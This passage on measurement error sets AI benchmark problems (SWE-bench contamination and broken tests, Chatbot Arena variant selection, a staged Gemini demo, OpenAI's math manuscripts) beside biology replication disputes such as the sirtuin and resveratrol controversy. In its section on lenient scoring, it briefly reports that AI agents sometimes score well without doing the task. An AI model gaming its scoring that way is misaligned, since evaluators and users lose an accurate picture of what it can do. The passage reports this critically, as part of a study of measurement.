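TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, so most of the 92-point gap remains when both models use the same setup. The adapted setup lets the model keep its own thoughts but doesn't contain solutions to the games, so the model still has to work out the rules. To learn how much the setup contributed to the rest of the gap, someone would have to run Sol on the adapted setup too.

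The standard setup is better for ranking models from different companies, because it gives them all the same tools. The adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. For a buyer, the setup that most resembles the product matters most. If the product preserves the model's reasoning, the 70.3% score understates what the buyer will get, and if it doesn't, the 100% score overstates it.

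Sampling error limits what any of these scores can show. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier Claude model, puts the number of games in the semi-private test at 55. If that number still holds, the formula gives a margin of about ±12 points for a score of 70.3%. This is an upper limit for a single run, because the formula treats every game as either passed or failed, and partial credit reduces the variation. The right units to count are games rather than levels, since a model that misunderstands a game is likely to fail several of its levels.

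The formula does not work at 100%, where it gives a margin of zero. A model that fails 5% of such games would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 55, so a model with a perfect score may still have a small failure rate. The rise from 99.9% in September to 100% in November is not evidence of improvement. Gemini's 97.5% is too close to the maximum score to help much in judging which company's model is better.

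The gap between the models is larger in the standard setup, where Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two scores came from separate sets of 55 games, the margin of error on that difference could be as large as ±16 points, and the lead might be luck. Because both models played the same games, comparing them game by game could give a much more precise answer. An 11-point lead would be convincing if Fable did better on nearly every game where the two differed, but not if each model won many games that the other lost.

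## Measurement artifacts: when the instrument produces the effect

More mice or more test questions reduce chance error, but they don't help when the test itself creates the effect. An artifact is an effect that comes from the way researchers measure something or set up an experiment. Let d be the true effect, a the artifact and e the chance error. Then:

measured effect = d + a + e

As a study grows, the random error e tends toward zero, but the artifact a stays the same. Repeating the experiment the same way will therefore expose a lucky result but reproduce an artifact.

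This happened with a fruit fly gene called *Indy*. *No Influence of Indy on Lifespan in Drosophila* describes a retest of the original flies, in which those with a mutated copy of the gene had a median lifespan of 68 days, compared with 46 for the controls. The mutant flies lived nearly as long as the first study had reported, so luck could not explain the result. The researchers then mated the mutants with another stock for eight generations, keeping the mutation but replacing most of the other genes. The medians were now 55 days with the mutation and 53 without it, so some other difference between the original lines had caused the gap.

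To find an artifact, researchers have to change the setup in a way that should leave the true effect alone.

### Sirtuins, from yeast to a $720 million purchase

Sirtuins are enzymes that remove small chemical groups, usually acetyl groups, from other proteins. Their reputation for extending life began with the yeast gene *SIR2*. Researchers can measure a yeast cell's lifespan by counting the daughter cells it buds off. In the late 1990s Kaeberlein, then in Leonard Guarente's laboratory at MIT, led a study in which deleting *SIR2* shortened this lifespan and boosting the gene extended it, as Naiman and Cohen recount in *The Contentious History of Sirtuin Debates* (2012).

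Researchers can also measure how long yeast cells survive once their food runs out. *Sirtuins are not conserved longevity genes* (Brenner, 2022) reports that *SIR2* shortens life on that measure. But that result first came out in 2005, when the search for longevity effects in animals was already well under way.

Tissenbaum and Guarente had tested the idea in worms in *Increased dosage of a sir-2 gene extends lifespan in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2001). Worms with extra copies of *sir-2.1*, the closest worm relative of the yeast gene, lived up to 50% longer. In a 2004 fly study, lifespan rose 18% in males and 29% in females. A gene that lengthened life in such different organisms might plausibly do so in people.

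In 2003 David Sinclair, who had trained with Guarente, reported that resveratrol, a compound in red wine, activated both the yeast enzyme and SIRT1, its closest human relative. Resveratrol also lengthened the lives of yeast cells. Sinclair co-founded Sirtris to develop sirtuin activators, and in 2007 he and the company described three compounds that seemed 1,000 times as potent as resveratrol. One of them made obese mice and rats more sensitive to insulin. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) bought Sirtris the next year for $720 million, which The New Republic describes as nearly double its stock-market value. By then, the main laboratory evidence that resveratrol activated the enzyme had been in dispute for three years.

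### The fluorescent tag

Sinclair's team had measured SIRT1's activity with light. They gave the enzyme a short piece of protein with an acetyl group and a fluorescent tag next to it. Once SIRT1 removed the acetyl group, a second enzyme could cut the tag loose, which made it glow. More light was supposed to mean that SIRT1 was more active, and adding resveratrol increased the light.

The obvious control is to leave out the tag and measure the reaction another way. Living cells don't contain the tag, so a drug that works in cells should not need it. In 2005 skeptics including Kaeberlein and Brian Kennedy, both former members of Guarente's laboratory, reported that resveratrol had no effect on the enzyme without the tag. Researchers at the drug companies Amgen and Pfizer later reached similar conclusions, as Scientific American's *Thinning the Fog around Sirtuins* recounts.

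The Pfizer team also tested the newer Sirtris compounds. Kay Ahn, who led the work, told Buchen (*Health benefits of red-wine chemical unclear*, 2010) that her team could replicate the earlier findings only with a fluorescent peptide. This failure was unusually informative because changing one ingredient made the effect appear or disappear.

Pfizer's mouse experiment was less decisive. The compounds did not lower blood sugar in obese mice, and a few of the mice died. Ahn did not want to conclude much from this, and Sinclair suggested that the compounds, which Pfizer had made itself, might have been impure.

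### The second mutation

The worm result had a different problem. Researchers were finding that the extra lifespan disappeared when they mated the long-lived worms with normal ones. David Gems, a geneticist at University College London, heard the rumors at conferences. He told Ledford, in *Longevity Genes Challenged by New Data Showing No Extension of Lifespan*, that he at first wanted somebody else to "clean up this mess". Nobody did, so he and collaborators at seven institutions investigated.

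Their main control was outcrossing, which means mating the altered animals with normal ones over several generations and keeping the descendants that still carry the gene of interest. On average, each mating halves the share of DNA from the original strain, except near that gene. After six matings, only about 1.6% remains, since (1/2)⁶ = 1/64. If the extra *sir-2.1* caused the longer life, the outcrossed worms should still live longer.

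Burnett, Valentini and colleagues reported in *Absence of effects of Sir2 overexpression on lifespan* (2011) that worms could produce extra sirtuin without living longer. Long life instead went with a mutation that affected sensory neurons. According to Xconomy's *Big Pharma Attempts to Extend Own Lifespan by Activating Sirtuins*, Guarente had not realized that the experimental worms in his 2001 study carried this mutation and the controls did not. The two groups therefore differed in two ways, but he attributed the whole gain in lifespan to the extra sirtuin.

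The team changed the comparison group for the flies. The original researchers had raised Sir2 levels by inserting DNA that switches the gene on, and inserted DNA can itself affect lifespan. The altered flies outlived ordinary flies, as before, but they did not outlive controls that carried inserted DNA without the extra Sir2.

Burnett and colleagues concluded that their findings cast doubt on the earlier results but did not rule out a role for sirtuins in animal lifespan. Gems went further than two failed claims in worms and flies can justify. In a press release carried by Medical Xpress' *Is the 'longevity gene' nearing the end of its life?* (2011), he said that sirtuins "appear to have nothing to do with extending life".

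### What the defenders got right about worms and flies

Guarente's laboratory agreed that the second mutation had inflated its result, but after removing that mutation, it still found that extra *sir-2.1* lengthened life by 10% to 14%. Stephen Helfand, who had led the fly work, pointed to a 2009 experiment in which his team fed flies a chemical that switched on extra Sir2. The controls were genetically identical flies that did not get the chemical, and the flies with extra Sir2 still lived longer. *Increased expression of Drosophila Sir 2 extends life span* defends this design on the grounds that it removes any concern about genetic background. But the chemical is itself a difference between the groups, so the design also needs a control in which flies without the switch eat the chemical.

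The two worm laboratories had both outcrossed their animals and still disagreed. Eight years later, Gems's own laboratory explained why in *A fln-2 mutation affects lethal pathology and lifespan in C. elegans* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which found that researchers had been using two different stocks as "normal" worms. One stock, which Gems's laboratory had used for its outcrosses, carries a mutation in the gene *fln-2* that protects worms against a lethal throat infection. In that stock, 13% of the worms died with the infection, compared with 37% in the other.

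The drug FUDR also mattered. Researchers add it to stop worms from producing offspring, which would otherwise crowd the dish. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of extra *sir-2.1* under each combination of conditions:

| Worm stock | With FUDR | Without FUDR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal *fln-2* | 27% longer life | No detectable effect |
| Mutated *fln-2* | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

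Extra sirtuin helped worms on FUDR survive the throat infection, so it made little difference to worms that the *fln-2* mutation already protected from it. Both laboratories therefore reported their results correctly. The 2011 study removed one artifact but introduced another, which hid an effect that occurs under some conditions.

Zhao and colleagues argue that an effect that depends on FUDR can still teach researchers something about the diseases of old age. That is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim from 2001. The mutation may also have distorted other research, since the team found it in 23 of the 50 strains it checked in its own collection.

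### Is resveratrol's effect real after all?

Sinclair replied that the tag in the resveratrol assay might imitate certain amino acids, which are also bulky and repel water. If SIRT1's natural targets have such an amino acid in the same position, resveratrol might speed up the enzyme's work on them, and the original assay would have given the right answer by accident.

Hubbard, Gomes and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for a Common Mechanism of SIRT1 Regulation by Allosteric Activators*, tested this with untagged pieces of natural proteins. Activators worked on pieces of two known SIRT1 targets, and when the team replaced the bulky amino acids, activation weakened or disappeared. The team then searched a database and found more than 400 other sequences with bulky amino acids in the right places. They tried five, and three supported activation.

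The paper's best evidence comes from changing a single amino acid in the enzyme SIRT1, at position 230. The change left SIRT1's ordinary activity intact but weakened its response to 117 activators. In mouse cells with the altered enzyme, the activators no longer improved the function of mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. A drug that acted only on a fluorescent tag should not be affected by a change to the enzyme, and these cells contained no tag.

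Many members of the team worked for Sirtris, and Sinclair was a paid consultant with patents licensed to the company. But a separate German group tested resveratrol on 6,802 natural sites and reported in *Sirt1 activation by resveratrol is substrate sequence-selective* (2013) that its effect depended on the target's sequence.

Brenner objects that the yeast and worm enzymes lack the amino acid at position 230. If activation requires it, resveratrol can't have lengthened the lives of yeast and worms by activating their sirtuins, the mechanism Sinclair had reported. This is a strong objection to the yeast and worm results, but it doesn't count against activation of the human enzyme, which has the amino acid.

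Reviewers still disagree. *Activation and inhibition of sirtuins* sides with the defenders and cites crystal structures of SIRT1 bound to a synthetic activator. *SIRT1 and SIRT2 Activity Control in Neurodegenerative Diseases* describes a structural study which concluded that activation by resveratrol depends on the tag. Both could be right, because the crystal structures show a synthetic compound and the other study concerns resveratrol. *SIRT1 in Neurodegenerative Diseases* calls resveratrol's status as a direct activator controversial.

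Even if activation is real, a compound that causes it may not be a useful drug. *Lysine Acetylation as a Regulatory Mechanism in Cardiometabolic Disease* reports that the Sirtris compound SRT2104 did not improve blood sugar control in a 28-day placebo-controlled trial in people with type 2 diabetes. The ITP found no lifespan benefit from resveratrol in mice. Four days after the 2013 paper appeared, GSK announced that it was closing Sirtris as a separate unit.

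### How review articles kept the claim alive

Brenner disputes the idea that sirtuins are longevity genes and blames review articles for much of its persistence. He describes hundreds of highly cited reviews that assume sirtuins lengthen life in yeast, worms and flies, cite one another for support, and rarely examine the original experiments. Researchers who learned the subject from such reviews would look for longevity effects and treat every failure to find one as an exception.

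In his example from fly research, a paper that credited Sir2 with the benefits of calorie restriction had more than 1,500 citations when he wrote. A later paper, in which flies short of amino acids lived much longer after losing one copy of the gene, had 13. The first paper had more time to collect citations and appeared in a far more prominent journal, and some of its citations must come from critics. Still, with a gap that large, many readers probably saw only one side of the evidence. *The sirtuin family in health and disease*, for instance, describes resveratrol as able to "extend the lifespan of many organisms, ranging from yeast to mammals".

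Brenner's opponents have some evidence too. *The sirtuin SIRT6 regulates lifespan in male mice* (2012) reports that extra SIRT6, another mammalian sirtuin, lengthened life in males by about 15% but not in females. The effect appeared in two separately created lines of mice, so it is less likely to be an accident of where the DNA was inserted. Naiman and Cohen thought this settled the debate over sirtuins in animals, but one study showing an effect in one sex is too little to settle it. The result also doesn't support the claims about resveratrol, whose supposed target is SIRT1. Mice with extra SIRT1 throughout the body were healthier in several ways but did not live longer.

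### Contamination, wrong answers and lenient scoring

Benchmarks produce artifacts too. The best known is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, and many benchmarks are public, so contamination can happen without anyone intending it. (Training for the test, discussed earlier, can inflate scores even without contamination.) A contaminated model may get the same high score every time, just as the worms with the hidden mutation lived long every time.

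Wrong answers in the scoring key cause a different distortion. Let p be the share of questions a model truly gets right, q the share with a wrong answer in the key, and r the chance that the model gives that same wrong answer. If wrong answers are as common among easy questions as among hard ones, then:

score = p(1 − q) + rq

Suppose 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong and a capable model almost never matches them. A model that is right 98% of the time scores 93.1%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 85.5%. The weaker model makes five times as many mistakes, but judging by the scores, it appears to make only about twice as many. Even a perfect model would score 95%. A model that scores 99% on such a test must be reproducing errors in the key, which suggests that it has seen the key.

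Scoring rules can also accept work that doesn't do the task. A scoring program checks only certain features of an answer, and an incomplete answer may have them. Some benchmarks have given credit to agents that do nothing, as Caban describes. AI agents sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, and training that rewards high scores can encourage this.

### SWE-bench Verified

All of these problems affected SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard benchmark for AI coding. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took real problem reports from 12 public Python software projects. A model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem. A scoring program then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other checks that the change hasn't broken anything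 else.

Many of these tasks were unfair. One hidden test required a warning message whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the problem report. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each one (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI removed every task in which any reviewer saw a serious problem and built the new benchmark from 500 of the rest.

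GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The model had not changed, so the broken tasks had apparently hidden much of its ability. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the removed tasks were impossible and not just hard.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining tasks were responsible for the slow progress. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a specific function name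 that the description didn't mention. In another, the tests covered three problems, but the description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies to the difficult tasks OpenAI chose to examine, not to all of them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The slowdown was therefore weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

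Contamination pushed scores the other way. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included details of the later software release that introduced that setting. Solving all 31 in a single scored run would add 6.2 points to the model's score.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for signs that they had memorized the tasks. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them to the models, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand.

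These examples leave little doubt that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work goes beyond this evidence. OpenAI did not estimate how many points came from memory, and a model that remembers a few fixes may still be able to work out many others. The benchmark had become a poor measure of progress, but that doesn't show that the models had stopped improving.

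### The replacement had flaws too

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but still runs the 484 tasks that work reliably on its systems.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, supervised by researchers, judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Nobody examined the unflagged tasks as closely, so more may be broken.

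These flaws did not only lower scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task gets 70% from those alone. To reach 80.3%, it must also pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those were easy to pass because their tests were weak and let incomplete fixes through, which was the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may have guessed unstated requirements or remembered them, although OpenAI found less contamination here than in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers may also have called some tasks broken that a good programmer could solve. Nobody can say whether 80.3% is too high or too low without knowing how much each of these contributed.

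OpenAI has a stake in these judgments, because it sells coding models and can blame a disappointing score on a flawed benchmark. But its audits also exposed contamination in its own model, and it retracted its earlier advice. It now favors having experts write test tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, which it admits is expensive.

### Checks that separate artifact from ability

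The most direct check for contamination is to give the model new questions, written after its training ended or never published. A lower score on them suggests that the model had memorized the old ones, but the new questions may also be harder. Testing people who have seen neither set can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose the model scores 85% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, while the people score 60% and 55%. The model's score fell by 15 points and theirs by 5, so about 10 points of the model's drop need another explanation. Contamination is a likely one, although questions that are slightly harder for people may be much harder for a model.

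Testers can also alter the old questions. They can change the names and numbers in a math problem, or rename the functions in a coding task or put a different bug in the same program. A model that understands the problem should do about as well as before, while one that remembers the answer may give the old answer to the new question. Like outcrossing, this keeps the part that should matter and replaces the rest. If the changes make the question harder, a capable model will look as if it had memorized the original answer. Small changes can also miss contamination if the model remembers the method and not just the answer.

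A third check is to withhold something the model should need, as OpenAI did when it gave Gemini only an identification number. If the model produces the correct fix without the problem in its prompt, skill can hardly be the reason. But if it can't recite the fix, that doesn't prove it never saw it, since exposure can help even when the model can't repeat the text.

None of these checks catches a scoring program that passes bad work. For that, people have to read the answers, preferably without knowing which model or person wrote them. They should read a random sample of both passing and failing answers. Let s be the share of answers that pass, f the share of passing answers that reviewers reject, and g the share of failing answers that they accept. The corrected score is:

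s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

Suppose 80% of a model's answers pass, but reviewers find that 15% of the passing answers are incomplete and 40% of the failing ones are correct. The corrected score is 68% + 8%, or 76%. Reviewing only the passing answers would have given 68%, and reviewing only the failing ones would have given 88%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started with tasks that the company's model often failed, so it was much better suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept incorrect ones.

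## Selective reporting and demonstrations

Reviewing a random sample of answers works because nobody chooses which answers the reviewers see. Published results rarely come from a random sample. A supplement company may run several trials and advertise one, and an AI developer may try a model on hundreds of problems and post the ones it solved. Even if every published result is genuine, readers can misjudge how often the treatment or the model works.

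### Existence claims and rate claims

An existence claim is a claim that something was done at least once, such as "an AI model has proved a theorem that nobody had proved before". A rate claim is about how often something succeeds over a defined set of attempts, such as "this model solves 9% of the problems on this list". One success is enough to establish an existence claim, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts. If someone publishes only the successes, readers can't tell whether ten solved problems came from 10 attempts, a success rate of 100%, or from 500, a rate of 2%.

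An existence claim still needs evidence that the success was genuine, and how much evidence it needs depends on whether the same thing could have happened anyway. A long, correct proof doesn't appear by accident, but an old dog may seem livelier after a month on a supplement because old dogs have good months and bad ones. For most longevity treatments, even showing that the treatment has ever helped anyone requires a comparison group.

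### Publication bias and changed endpoints

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. Suppose laboratories test 100 supplements, of which ten work. Their trials detect a real benefit 80% of the time and wrongly find a benefit in a useless supplement 5% of the time. On average, they will find eight real successes and 4.5 false ones. If only the successes are published, 36% of the published benefits are false, even though no laboratory did anything wrong. With small trials that detect a real benefit only 20% of the time, the false share rises to 69%.

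Selective reporting also makes real effects look larger than they are. Suppose a drug adds 20 days to a mouse's life, and each study has a standard error of 20 days. A gain must reach about 39 days to be statistically significant, so if journals publish only significant gains, every published estimate will be nearly double the true figure or more.

Selection can happen inside a single trial too. If a drug has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Outcomes in a real trial usually overlap, which makes the chance smaller. A team that presents the successful outcome as the trial's main one after seeing the results has changed its endpoint. Medical researchers guard against this by registering the main outcome in advance. An AI developer that runs a new model on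 20 benchmarks and announces the best five scores has made a similar choice, but readers usually have no register to check it against.

Even when a paper reports everything, a press statement about it may claim more than the data support.

### A supplement for old dogs

In 2024 a dispute broke out over LeapYears, a chewable dog supplement made by Animal Biosciences. David Sinclair, the Harvard geneticist known for his work on resveratrol, had founded the company with his brother. The supplement combines a senolytic with a compound meant to raise levels of NAD+, a molecule that cells need for energy and that declines with age.

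*A randomized, controlled clinical trial demonstrates improved owner-assessed cognitive function* (Simon, Russell and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial behind the dispute. Researchers at North Carolina State University enrolled 70 dogs aged ten or over with mild to moderate cognitive impairment and randomly assigned them to a full dose, a low dose or a placebo. Neither the owners nor the researchers knew which treatment each dog received. The two main outcomes at three months were the owner's rating of the dog's cognition on a questionnaire and the dog's activity, recorded by a collar monitor.

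The full-dose, low-dose and placebo groups differed significantly in owner-rated cognition (p = 0.02), and the full-dose dogs improved most. The groups did not differ in activity or in performance on the researchers' own tests of attention and impulse control. The team also counted how many dogs got worse on the questionnaire, the kind of comparison it had used to set the sample size. Two of 18 full-dose dogs got worse, compared with six of 21 on the low dose and eight of 20 on placebo, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

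SkeptVet's *Evidence Update* (2024), a blog post by a veterinarian, gives the average questionnaire scores from the team's data, on a scale from 16 to 80 where lower is better.

| Group | Start | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 38.5 | 35.9 | 37.1 | 37.3 |
| Low dose | 41.5 | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.7 |
| Full dose | 39.8 | 38.7 | 35.7 | 39.6 |

The full-dose dogs were about four points better after three months, but almost back where they started after six. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement did not last, but suggest this is not surprising because six months is a long time in the life of an old dog.

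There is no sign that the team swapped its main outcomes. A conference abstract, *A randomized controlled clinical trial of senolytic and NAD+ precursor* (Simon, Russell and colleagues, 2024), lists the same two, although it came out after the trial and so can't prove what the team had planned. But the positive result is fragile. A simple way to allow for several tests is to multiply the p-value by the number of tests. With two main outcomes, the p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.04, which is still significant, but counting the comparison of dogs that got worse as a third test raises it to 0.06, which is not significant.

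On February 29, 2024, before any journal had published the trial, Animal Biosciences (2024) issued a press release in which Sinclair called the product "the first supplement proven to reverse aging in dogs". At most, the trial found that a treatment temporarily improved one symptom of old age, as judged by the dogs' owners. It did not measure aging, and a treatment can improve a symptom of old age without reversing aging, as reading glasses do.

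Matt Kaeberlein resigned from the Academy for Health and Lifespan Research, where Sinclair was president. Kaeberlein co-directs a large study of aging in dogs and had disputed Sinclair's resveratrol results years earlier. He told von Zielbauer (2025), in *The Longevity Scientist Willing to Call Out Grifters and Liars*, that Sinclair had "lied". Kaeberlein advises a company that sells a different supplement, though he told von Zielbauer that academic scientists should not be involved in selling supplements. SkeptVet reports that on March 12 the academy announced Sinclair's resignation as president.

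Sinclair said the release had misquoted him. According to Business Insider, he said he had approved the words "proven to reverse the effects of aging". The company replaced the quotation with one that called the product the first supplement "shown to reverse the effects of age related decline in dogs". The new wording is better because treating an effect of aging is a much smaller achievement than reversing aging. But the corrected release still reported positive results for frailty and engagement as well as cognition, although the trial found no significant difference between the groups in frailty or activity. The researchers revised their claim to fit the data more closely than the company did. Their preprint's title included the phrase "improved cognitive function", and the published version added "owner-assessed".

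Some critics dismissed the result too readily. SkeptVet first wrote that none of the differences at three months were significant, and corrected this after a reader pointed out the p-value of 0.02. The post still concludes that the main outcome clearly did not show the treatment to be effective, which treats a doubtful positive as a negative. The trial may have been too small. Its designers expected most untreated dogs to get worse, because five of six dogs in their preliminary data had done so over six months. Only 40% of the placebo dogs got worse in three months, which left less decline for the supplement to prevent. A larger trial might confirm the benefit or show that it was due to chance.

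### The best of 27

Choosing the best of several test scores has an effect that is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer tests N versions of a model that are all equally good, and each score contains an independent chance error that follows a bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average. The chance that every version scores below that level is:

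Φ(z)ᴺ

With 27 versions, the best score is at least 1.95 standard deviations above the average about half the time, because Φ(1.95) is about 0.975 and 0.975²⁷ is about one half. The average value of the best score is slightly higher, at 2.0 standard deviations above the average.

| Equally good versions tested | Average luck of the best one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
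| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Selecting the best of just two versions creates some bias, and going from ten to 50 adds less than one might expect. On a fixed benchmark, selection inflates the score a little less than the table suggests, because all the versions answer the same questions and so partly share the same chance errors.

In practice, versions of a model usually differ in quality, and choosing the best one is then partly a sensible way to find the best model. Let V be the variance in true quality between versions and E the variance of the chance error. If both follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead that is real is, on average:

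V/(V + E)

If true quality has a standard deviation of 15 points and the error has a standard deviation of 5, 90% of the lead reflects true quality. If the two standard deviations are swapped, only 10% does.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena is a popular website for comparing language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores on a scale like chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its matches against the lower-scored model, and one with a 10-point lead should win about 51%.

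In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena and did not have to publish all the scores. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten to Google between January and March 2025, but found none from academic laboratories. They argue that a company can submit many variants, release the one that scores best, and so rank higher than it deserves.

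"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment on Chatbot Arena in which two identical copies of a small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The site's operator, LMArena, first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies can't report the highest score from testing. This reply disappointed Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, because it didn't address the main point, which is that a company that can see all the private scores can choose to release the model with the highest one.

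A longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, is more convincing. It makes four main points:

- The testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every company. LMArena had itself helped Cohere, the employer of many of the paper's authors, to test nine unreleased models.
- The two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise.
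- The paper's claim that private testing could add 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.
- New votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the bias shrinks toward zero.

LMArena is right about the simulation. Singh and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about the size of the simulated gain, since a summary gives about 100 points from ten variants and the main text gives about 50 points from 20. But the point about noise supports the critics, because the best of many scores is likely to be one that noise has raised. The margins for the identical copies were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that error, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 21 points from luck, enough to pass several competitors. LMArena's figure of 11 points for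 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5 points, which would still give the best of 27 a gain of about 10.

A reasonable estimate of the gain from luck is 10 to 20 points. This estimate is hypothetical for Meta, because Singh and colleagues did not have the private scores and could not tell how Meta chose which model to release.

New votes do reduce the bias, but only slowly if the old votes still count. An 11-point gain from 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 points after another 3,000 votes, and to about 1 point after another 27,000. LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten models at once. Ignoring all votes cast before the company chose a model would remove this bias completely.

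Each private variant also collects visitors' requests, which a company can use for training, and new votes can't remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The experiment is a good example of how training for a test can inflate a score, though LMArena fairly objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

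### The Gemini video

In December 2023 Google published a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw. It commented on a drawing of a duck as the person drew it, and recognized a game of rock, paper, scissors. Google had actually given the model still images from the footage along with written prompts, and the human voice in the video was reading parts of those prompts. The prompt for the game included a hint that it was a game. The video's description said that Google had shortened the answers and reduced the delays, but it did not mention the still images or written prompts.

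Viewers took the video as proof that Gemini could hold a spoken conversation about live video. It had not done so even once, which is a more basic problem than a hidden failure rate. The footage did support a narrower claim, that the model could interpret a series of images with some help from text. People who concluded that the whole idea was fake were also soon proved wrong, because about a year later both Google and OpenAI were offering live conversations about video.

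### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems (OpenAI, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, repeated a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. If that rumor were true and failures cost as much as successes, each solution would have cost about $100,000, though the ten proofs would be no less correct.

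OpenAI disclosed more on October 6, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions for special cases of another 27%. It also reports that 42% of the results came with complete computer-checked proofs.

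One of these is a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. At the time, this was a huge step toward the Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. Leech and colleagues count 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. The withdrawals hardly affect the overall figures, since they make up 0.4% of the manuscripts, but they show how one mistake can spread through linked papers. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, for instance, relies on two other new results from the same release.

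| Claim | Do the figures support it? |
|---|---|
| An AI model has solved problems that had defeated mathematicians. | Yes, and most firmly where a computer has checked the proof. |
| The model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems OpenAI gave it. | Yes: 372 of about 4,000 is 9.3%. |
| It fully solved about 6% of them. | Yes, on Leech and colleagues' breakdown: 63% of 372 is about 234. |
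| It would solve 9% of the problems a mathematician might bring to it. | No, because those problems may be easier or harder than OpenAI's. |
| When the model presents a proof, the proof is almost always right. | No, because the figures leave out any wrong proofs that OpenAI discarded before the release. |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of roughly three hours of computing per result by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. That average leaves out failed attempts. If each of those also took three hours, the total would be about 32 hours for every problem with a result. The average also doesn't apply to the zeta function result, which OpenAI obtained by a different procedure. That result is evidence that such a result can be obtained, but not of what the standard procedure can do.

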